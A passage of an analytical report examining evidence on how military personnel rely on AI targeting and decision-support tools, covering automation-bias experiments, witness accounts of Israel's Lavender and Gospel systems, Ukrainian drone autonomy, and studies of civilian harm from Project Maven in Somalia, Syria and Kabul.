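Switching also does not necessarily show bias, because someone whose first answer is wrong ought to accept a correction. More direct evidence comes from respondents who had done badly in practice, whose switching accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. Confidence in one's own skill mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect score.

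### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment in May 2025 with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents to the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

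| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

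The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The analysis covers only the easy rounds, where every respondent could have checked the advice against the picture. The adjusted figures account for differences in AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex.

Cadets also paid more attention than the young public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent from one still in testing, while the young public hardly distinguished between the two. The paper reports these rates on a lower scale than the overall 14 per cent, so the ratio is a safer guide than the levels. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made no significant difference to either group. In the experiment, the "well-tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were responding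 to a description unrelated to its accuracy. The same attention to testing would be useful in a headquarters that received honest test results.

*What is Human in Judgment* suggests that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. Its regression gives little support to the AI explanation, since background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and public remained after the adjustment. Military training could still be the cause, but so could selection, since West Point admits capable people and fewer than half of those invited took part. Timing could also matter, because the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when AI tools were much less common.

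The refusal figures of 44 and 45 per cent should be read with more caution. The paper treats them as algorithm aversion and concludes that training had not reduced it. But the cadets' percentages are shares of 516 rounds, which is about the number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice, right or wrong. The advice would have been right in about 258 of those rounds. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion, so if all of them were refusals, cadets who scored 77 per cent in practice would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count much more likely includes cases in which a cadet's first answer was already right and the cadet sensibly kept it. A proper measure of aversion would use only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

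In both studies, people who were better at the task changed their answers less often. The cadets' low switching rate also fits the falling part of the nine-country curve, since their average AI background was well above the level at which switching peaked. The second study took its public sample from the first, so the two do not independently confirm each other. AI background predicted switching in the nine-country survey but did not predict mistakes in the comparison with cadets.

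### Approving strikes and pulling triggers

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, comes closer to the decisions made in a targeting headquarters than identifying aircraft silhouettes does, since that task has a right answer and puts no bystanders at risk. The study ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a detailed replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

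Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross and summarises it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, but more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises lawyers and ethicists for assuming it without data, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

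The result is evidence against any claim that soldiers will automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to hesitate. Approving fewer strikes when software recommends them is aversion only if the software was at least as reliable as the human officers, and an approval rate doesn't establish that. A higher approval rate after people receive more detail also doesn't prove that they approved the right strikes. To test whether people judged correctly, researchers would need cases in which some of the recommended targets were lawful and others were mistakes.

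*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which the decisions did have right answers. In it, 81 officer cadets sat at a screen and played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, filmed with actors, and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Their orders required positive identification of hostile intent before shooting. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

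Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, and they suggest that the cadets ignored the software because of this warning and their trust in their own eyes. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

Although the cadets ignored the labels, they did not always decide well. In one series of clips, a person emerged from a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera, and cadets made far fewer correct decisions when it was a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply about 93 per cent correct decisions for the rifle and 29 per cent for the camera in the clearer footage. Some of those clips included correct labels, but cadets still often made the wrong decision about the person with the camera.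 Even a tool that identifies objects perfectly cannot prevent such errors if the gunner disregards it.

Surveys of attitudes are a poor substitute for such tests, since Raees and Papangelis conclude that people's stated trust does not reveal whether they rely on a system appropriately. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions. The officers said they would trust it more for non-lethal purposes, with greater precision, some human control and international oversight. These answers are useful for designing policy.

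### Explanations, stated confidence and time pressure

The Israeli result shows that added detail can make people more willing to act on software. Developers often propose explanations to correct misplaced trust, but whether these make people more discerning depends on how easily they can check them. In the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone, and otherwise could increase it. An explanation that points to a launch rail in the photograph takes seconds to check. One that cites three weeks of telephone contacts may take longer to verify than the original analysis took, so the officer either spends the afternoon checking it or accepts it unchecked.

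In the review by Raees and Papangelis, explanations that showed similar examples or highlighted the features behind an answer had no clear effect on appropriate reliance. This matters more with language models because they produce an explanation for everything. Their fluency increases perceived credibility, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Wood and Rebera add that opacity depends on the user, so an explanation that satisfies a system's developer may mean little to a captain. Developers who retrain software every few weeks may also replace a model before anyone has finished examining it. None of the military experiments covered here gave officers a language model to question, which is a considerable gap now that headquarters use such models.

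There is little evidence on how displaying an AI's confidence affects people's decisions. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures with no effect, but they base this on one study. The "high confidence" advisers in the aircraft task came with a sentence about testing, not a score such as the 0.81 on the truck under the trees. The task therefore doesn't show how much officers change their minds when 0.81 becomes 0.61, which is important for any army that sets thresholds by such scores.

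Time pressure probably increases reliance, although the aircraft task cannot isolate its effect. Respondents switched three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds cut the time from ten seconds to seven, but also hid one of the identifying features and always came last. Earlier research in aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to.

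The most promising measure is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved reliance, along with asking for a second opinion. However, 20 of the 22 studies in their review already asked for a first answer before showing the advice, in order to measure how people switched, and the aircraft task did the same. This may have reduced the bias that the experiments were meant to measure. In the Maven Smart System, the yellow box is already on the image when the analyst looks, so automation bias there could be higher than in these results.

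### When following the machine is reasonable

The rate at which people follow wrong advice from a machine cannot by itself prove bias. If a tool is right more often than its user, following it is rational, even though doing so will sometimes lead to a mistake. Rejecting its advice whenever the user has doubts would lead to more mistakes.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate reasonable reliance from bias. They measure reliance as the probability that a person adopts the machine's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often each source is right in each kind of case. The comparison distinguishes reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, from discrimination loss, which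 comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose an officer and a classifier disagree about whether each of 100 vehicles is military or civilian (the numbers here are invented). In the 80 clear images, the classifier is right 68 times and the officer 12 times. In the 20 images with snow, the classifier is right twice and the officer 18 times.

| How the officer decides | Times the officer follows the software | Correct decisions |
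|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 100 | 70 |
| Follows it 80 times, regardless of snow | 80 | 62 |
| Follows it in 50 of the clear images only | 50 | 65 |
| Follows it in every clear image and never in snow | 80 | 86 |

The officer in the last row does as well as the information allows, but still follows wrong advice 12 times and refuses right advice twice. A simple count would show these as 12 cases of automation bias and 2 of algorithm aversion. The second officer follows the software just as often but loses 24 correct decisions by following it in the wrong cases. Knowing that the software fails in snow would help that officer, but being told to trust it less would not.

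The officer who always follows the software relies on it too much by this standard, but still beats the two officers in the middle of the table. Guo and colleagues cite many studies that match the finding Collins quotes, that people who see a model's answer can still do worse than the model alone. For a commander, this is the strongest evidence against adding a human reviewer who has no reason to know better than the software. A reviewer who knows when the software fails can still help, and accounts for all 16 extra correct decisions in the last row of the table.

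The same reasoning changes the interpretation of the West Point result. When advice is right half the time, people who disagree with it should keep their first answer if they are more accurate than a coin toss. The cadets were more accurate, scoring 77 per cent in practice. The young public scored 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers, so they were close to guessing and lost little by following the advice. They had also read that some of the advisers were extensively tested, and had no reason to suspect that the testing made no difference. Some of what the study counts as automation bias was therefore a fair response to a misleading label. The adjustment for practice scores should remove part of this problem, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

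*What is Human in Judgment* cites a review in which people made more automation errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied, because they had learned that checking was rarely worth the effort. Checking less may be sensible over a thousand recommendations, but it can still let a serious error through. A study of officers using an accurate tool therefore needs enough rounds for them to relax before the first serious error appears.

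### What a screen leaves out

Nobody in these experiments was in danger or had been awake for 20 hours. The West Point cadets earned bonus points for finishing the survey, whether or not they identified any aircraft correctly. Their adviser was a team member, whereas a junior analyst who rejects a nomination may have to explain the delay to a colonel. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes reported checks of under a minute in Gaza to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. The aircraft task did not include that pressure or fatigue.

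These missing conditions may not all have the same effect. Fatigue and a long queue would probably make officers check less. Danger might make them reject reassuring information from a machine, as it did on the Vincennes, and the prospect of killing civilians made the Israeli participants more reluctant to act on software. No single factor would therefore convert the cadets' 8.3 per cent into the rate in a headquarters.

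The participants also differ from targeting staff. Cadets in their early twenties have not spent years with one district or one sensor, so they lacked the local knowledge that might justify overruling a machine. Experienced staff might catch more errors because they have that knowledge, or fewer because the software has nearly always been right. Twenty of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or paid online workers, so research on civilian tasks does little to establish which is more likely.

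The largest remaining gap for intelligence work is in research on errors of omission, where people miss a problem because software did not flag it. In the West Point experiment, respondents who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so it could not show whether people stop looking when the software flags nothing. A headquarters risks this error whenever it assumes that a file with no flags is correct. An experiment could test this by comparing how many analysts notice an outdated entry that software has missed with how many notice the same entry when no software has checked the file.

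## What users of the systems in Gaza and Ukraine report

None of those experiments followed staff as they used software that kept proposing targets through weeks of war. Israeli intelligence officers and Ukrainian drone crews have done this work, and some have described it. Their accounts can reveal habits that no manual would include. But they choose what to tell, and outsiders can check only part of it.

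### The Israeli witnesses

Most public knowledge of how Israel uses its targeting software comes from anonymous soldiers. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) quoted six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. A documentary called *NAZA*, after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, followed in September 2026. Its directors say in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers at night on the rooftops of Tel Aviv over three years. Most were intelligence officers who worked at screens, away from the fighting.

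These numbers do not add up to 37 separate witnesses. Abraham and Szor had published some of the film's testimony in earlier reports. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 also shared the Lavender accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage relies on the same people. Some of the most specific details come from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied to the film that nobody could verify who the interviewees were, or whether they had served at all. Readers can't check this themselves and have to trust the journalists. But the witnesses seem to have had different motives, since Abraham and Szor report that some spoke out of guilt or shame and others out of pride in their professional work.

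### How Gospel and Lavender reportedly work

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures as targets. The IDF (2024, updated October 2026) describes a tool that combines large, separate datasets and points analysts to objects that may have links to an armed group. Earlier official descriptions were bolder. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in May 2021 its new AI-based system produced 100 a day. A member of the unit that prepares targets told +972 that staff worked from a checklist and felt judged by how many targets they generated.

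According to Abraham's sources, Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers train the software on known members, and it then looks for their characteristics in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

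Human Rights Watch (2024) says Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contain some people whom the army has labelled as militants and many more who are unlabelled. An unlabelled person may be a civilian or an undiscovered militant, so the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender and inferred the method from a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI. It believes the tool presented was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

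Officers set the score above which someone becomes a possible target. Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, and B said that the number kept changing and this was its peak. B also said that on days when too few people scored high enough, officers attacked at a lower threshold because commanders were shouting for more targets.

An invented example shows the effect of lowering the threshold. Suppose 20,000 people score above 90, and 95 per cent of them are militants. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 10,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants. The whole list is still 83 per cent correct, but four in ten of the people added are civilians.

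Other software then links the marked people to their homes. One such program, Where's Daddy?, alerts an officer when a marked person appears to have entered the family house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said, "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

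### Twenty seconds per target

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified links to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved its lists for general use. From then on, the sources said, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence behind a junior target.

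B reported spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, mainly to confirm from a voice that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B claimed to have contributed nothing to the decision beyond "a stamp of approval". The voice check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, and B said phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

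If one in ten of the 37,000 was wrong, the army had marked 3,700 people in error, and the Lieber Institute likewise infers that the software may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The true number could be higher, because officers reportedly moved the threshold after the accuracy check, and a check made at one threshold does not apply to another. Sample size is a lesser problem, since a random sample of 300 would put the true rate within about three and a half percentage points of 90 percent.

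The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 had been militants, Lavender would have found 33,300, more than the Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members that +972 cites. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for some of the difference, but the software would still have had to find the great majority of militants in Gaza, including junior ones whom B said Israel had not routinely tracked. More probably, the 90 per cent applied to a shorter list, or the army used a broad definition of a militant. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

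The sample also tested only whether a person had links to Hamas. A strike can hit the intended person only if the phone still belongs to him and he is at home. If each of these three judgements were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right 73 per cent of the time. Abraham's sources said the target was not in the house when the bomb fell on several occasions.

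Some officers defended the system. B trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October. This argument is serious because grief and anger do distort judgement, but the software could keep them out of only the scoring. People still chose the threshold and the number of civilian deaths to accept, and several witnesses described the mood at the time as vengeful. Another officer thought that verifying targets was worth an analyst's time for senior commanders but not for junior militants. This saves time, but it means that analysts do the least checking on the people the army knew least about.

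### When a civilian's life resembles a fighter's

Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. People in all these groups can have the same contacts as a militant without being militants themselves.

A hypothetical civil defence worker in Gaza City could have nearly every characteristic on the commander's list without ever having fought anyone. He might share a WhatsApp group with a militant because they live on the same street and the group arranges water deliveries. He might have bought his phone second-hand, moved four times with his family since the bombing began, and changed his number when a network failed.

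Some of those characteristics also stop being useful evidence in a war. Frequent moves may help to identify a man in hiding when few other people move house. But by late 2023, 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes, according to UN figures that +972 cites, so an analyst could learn almost nothing from a change of address. Unless developers had adjusted for this, the war would have raised the scores of ordinary people. Better data could fix part of the problem, but the software would need labelled examples of displaced civilians, and positive-unlabelled learning starts without any.

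Somebody who knew the street could explain the WhatsApp group in a sentence. An analyst in Israel usually has no neighbour to ask, but may have other evidence that did not contribute to the score. A captured membership list might settle whether the man belongs to an armed group, and a few more minutes of listening might reveal that the voice on the phone is a teenager's, but an analyst with twenty seconds has no time for either check.

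Estimates of civilian harm that rely on phones can also miss people. In 2024, Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the data. It warns that estimates based on phone signals become less accurate when people have no electricity, because an occupied house may appear empty if the phones inside have no charge.

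### What the army disputes

The IDF rejects the officers' account, most recently in a seven-point rebuttal of the film. Ben Kimon (2026) reports the rebuttal in detail in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

| Subject | What officers told Abraham | What the IDF says |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | It scores people and marked some 37,000 of them (four sources) | It is a database that organises existing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
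| Human checks | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is a man (B) | An analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised officer must approve the target |
| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant (one source for each figure) | Directives never gave automatic approval for a fixed number |
| The decision | Staff treated the output "as if it were a human decision" | AI has never independently selected a target, and commanders decide whether to strike |

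Much of what both sides say can be true. The IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. An army can require an independent examination, and a tired officer can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The statement that AI has never independently selected a target is also consistent with B's account, in which a person approved every name. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

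In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to estimate who might be one. That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said that the army first used it in Gaza in 2021. The presentation is better evidence than any anonymous interview, because an officer gave it before the war and was praising the tool. It shows that the army had such software, but not how carefully officers checked its results after October 2023.

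The IDF's strongest objection is that the interviewees mostly knew the early intelligence work, not the later planning and approval of strikes. B said that permission to bomb also depended on an estimate of civilian harm. But a later stage can correct a mistaken identity only if someone there checks it again, and an officer estimating damage to a house has little reason to ask whether the man inside is a militant. Similarly, nobody at the farm went back to check whether the truck was a launcher.

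The witnesses also disagree about timing. Automatic approval reportedly began about two weeks into the war, and one source said the army started tracking everyone marked by Lavender some weeks later. An officer called E recalled that the mass bombing of junior militants' homes lasted only the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E is right, the bombing was ending just as reliance on Lavender began. The witnesses may have seen different parts of the campaign, so one officer's routine may not have been the practice of the whole army.

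Ben Daniel's (2026) opinion essay, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, gives some support to B's account of pressure. It recounts an Israeli newspaper's report of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The army did not have that many approved targets. This account of the meeting is second-hand, but in it the demand for targets comes from the top of the government, far above the junior staff whom +972 interviewed.

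Several consistent witnesses can establish that a practice existed, but not how common it was, how often the software was wrong or how many people died because of it. The IDF could determine how common the practice was from its own computers, which would normally record when an officer opened and approved a file and what score the person had at the time. If officers rejected many of Lavender's suggestions after long reviews, the IDF could refute B's account more convincingly with those records than with another statement about directives. The IDF says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents, so it may also know how often it struck the wrong person.

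### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, more of the witnesses give their names, but many of them make the software or promote it for the government. They mostly talk about a different problem, which is that pilots steer small attack drones by live video, and Russian jamming often cuts the radio link during the last part of the flight. Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of these drones, and that new pilots might manage only 10 per cent. He predicted that AI could raise the rate to about 80 per cent. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for CSIS, gives a similar improvement, from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

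These figures measure steering accuracy. In the most common arrangement, the pilot chooses a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it after the link fails. A person has therefore identified the target, usually seconds before impact. The hit rate does not measure whether the vehicle was worth hitting, and the software also makes a drone more likely to hit a wreck if it has locked on to one.

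Jamming creates pressure to automate the choice of target as well, because a drone that loses contact before its pilot has found a target is otherwise wasted. Saker, a Ukrainian company, built a drone that it said could recognise 64 types of military object. Its spokesperson told New Scientist in 2023 that the drone had attacked without human oversight on a small scale. This claim comes from the company itself and did not include an error rate. Crews can also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without radio, though the cable limits range and can snag or break.

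Developers of more autonomous systems, such as Swarmer, whose software coordinates groups of drones, have often continued to require a person's approval before a strike. This makes practical sense at the front because the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use Soviet-designed tanks and vehicles captured from each other, so software may identify a vehicle's model correctly but not which side is using it. A pilot may know that a friendly crew is due back along the vehicle's route within the hour.

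### Camouflage, decoys and wrecks

Soldiers on both sides also change how their equipment looks. They hang nets over guns and weld cages and metal sheets on to tanks until the outline barely resembles a tank's. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2023 that Saker's drone could recognise equipment even under camouflage. Maven's trouble with snow and turretless tanks is a reason to doubt this, but the ministry may be right in some cases, since a net that hides a truck from one angle may leave it obvious from another.

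Decoys work by imitating what a system is looking for. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that their army had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that Russia badly wanted to destroy. Within weeks, they said, the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had spotted the copies and passed on their positions. The officials had an obvious interest in boasting, but an American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have destroyed more of the launchers than the United States had sent, which fits their story.

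Whoever approved those Russian strikes apparently mistook the wooden launchers for real ones, so the episode is evidence against the reliability of people as much as of software. A decoy is hardest to keep convincing over time, because a real launcher arrives, leaves tracks, needs fuel and ammunition, and moves after it fires. An analyst who has watched the site for a day is more likely to notice the lack of activity, and software is more likely to detect it if it compares images over time instead of assessing each one separately.

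Ukraine has plenty of material to train such software on. Oleksandr Dmitriiev, the founder of OCHI, a system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters in late 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022. Recognition has probably improved a lot since these accounts, but the other side can also study which disguises work.

### Two different problems

In Gaza, the software reportedly had to infer a person's status from years of surveillance. In Ukraine, it mostly has to recognise an object, often a disguised one. Large amounts of data help more with recognising objects. A detector will probably get better at finding tanks under nets if it is trained on another million images of them, but adding a million phone records may only show more civilians who know militants, in a territory where Hamas ran the government and employed the police.

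Mistakes also come to light differently in the two wars. A Ukrainian crew often has a second drone overhead and may see within minutes that it has hit a plywood decoy. It has lost a drone, but it can warn others. When a bomb destroys a house in Gaza, the man whom the software marked may be under the rubble with his family, and an aerial image does not show whether he was a fighter. If the army records him as one, it counts his death as a success, and his contacts may come under slightly more suspicion.

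## Strike records and the comparison with human-only targeting

An army that counts mistaken killings as successes cannot tell from its own files whether software has made its strikes more accurate. Outside researchers can count dead civilians, but they rarely know which strikes used the software. Nobody has yet shown publicly whether machine-assisted strikes hit the right people more or less often than strikes that people plan alone. The most direct attempt at a comparison concerns Somalia.

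### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Project Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia from which US special forces fought the armed group al-Shabaab. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares US strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. The Intercept, a US news site, published the study jointly with Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from military action. Airwars supplied the counts. The table uses the study's figures as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row gives deaths per strike.

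| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not establish that the software made strikes more dangerous, although a reader could easily infer that from the headline.

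The higher toll per strike might be due to chance. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. If the underlying risk had been the same in both periods, a gap this large would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

### What else changed in Somalia

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Because the new rules and the software came so close together, splitting the data at December 2017 can't separate their effects.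 Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and notes that Maven's designers also wanted more strikes, since they built it to find more targets faster.

It is also unclear how much anyone in Somalia used the software. According to Lawfare's summary of Manson's book on Maven, special operators found an early version useless and disconnected it. Even after a contractor had helped them to use it, more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that errors such as mistaking a cloud for a bus made operators furious, and they stopped using it. If crews at Baledogle did the same, many of the 153 strikes were human-only in practice, and the study mostly compares people under strict rules with people under loose ones.

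On the other hand, developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, so the software should have handled the terrain there better than in most places. But the people in charge may have been less careful there. Colin Carroll, who oversaw Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

Palantir responded to the study by saying that its "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians. But when Maven reached Somalia, the Pentagon's technology partner was Google. Google withdrew in 2018 after its staff protested, and Palantir replaced it. The Somali figures are therefore a poor test of the Maven Smart System.

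The counts of civilian harm are uncertain too. On 1 April 2018, a US strike near the town of El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child. US Africa Command announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians, but admitted the two deaths a year later, according to The Intercept (2019). When The Intercept (2020) examined the command's internal documents, these were still the only civilian casualties it had accepted from more than a decade of strikes and raids in the country. For the first half of 2019 alone, the documents listed seven reports of American or allied attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

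Airwars finds many more deaths than the command does, but its attributions are open to question. An article in Hiiraan Online objects that Airwars sometimes infers an American role from general references to "international partners", which could describe other forces active in Somalia. Airwars grades single-source reports of casualties as weak. If local reporting improved after 2017, that accounts for part of the apparent rise in harm. But the true rise was larger than it appears if al-Shabaab or the government made witnesses more afraid to talk.

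Repeating the study with newer data would be harder because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, counts 106 strikes that the command had acknowledged in 2026 by 3 December.

### A van at Barisha

Shabibi could not tell which of the Somali strikes used Maven, but describes one in Syria that reportedly did. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the village of Barisha to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a labourer at an olive press, was on his way home in a van with two friends. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who relies on Manson's book for Maven's part, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander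 called in an attack. Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

On this account, the software worked correctly, because there was a vehicle on the road. People decided that it was hostile, and their reasons changed. A US defence official first told NPR (2019) that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on American helicopters. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, later said that it had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards US forces.

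A June 2020 military assessment gave another reason, that the men had ignored warning fire. NPR (2023) found that this fire gave them little warning. Troops had fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said he and his friends saw no such fire. The pilot also thought the van had exploded as if it carried weapons, and fired a rocket at the men as they fled. The Pentagon could not confirm what caused the explosions, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), and there is no record that anyone from the Pentagon contacted Barakat. Larry Lewis, interviewed for the same report, calls the strike a misidentification, in which troops mistake a civilian for a threat.

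The military rejected the claim of civilian harm as "not credible". Just Security's *A New Standard for Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that one reason was missing metadata, the information in an image file about when and where the picture was taken. The Pentagon later opened a second review but never released the results. The official count therefore shows no civilian harm from the attack, and a study that relied on that count would record the attack as a success for machine-assisted targeting.

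Whether Maven caused the deaths depends on what would have happened without it. The van might have driven past unnoticed, or a helicopter crew might have seen it a minute later, at closer range and with less time to think. The early detection seems more likely than not to have mattered, since the human observers had missed the vehicle, but nobody outside the military can check this.

Detecting more can also save lives. Manson told Texas Public Radio that US forces called off a strike because a farmer was walking across the field. People had taken about 40 seconds to notice him. When staff tested Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*. People stopped that strike without the software's help, but with a missile already on its way, 39 seconds could decide whether a farmer lives. The software's task was much the same in this case as at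 Barisha, and the outcome depended on what people took the detected object to be.

### Eight hours over Kabul

Human analysts made a similar mistake in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport. The analysts watched a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours and believed it was carrying a bomb. A US drone then fired a missile at the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

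The Kabul strike is a reasonable baseline for human interpretation because the official accounts attribute the error to people, and nothing published links Maven to the choice of target. However, the software was in use in Kabul that month, as *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven counted the crowds at the airfield during the evacuation.

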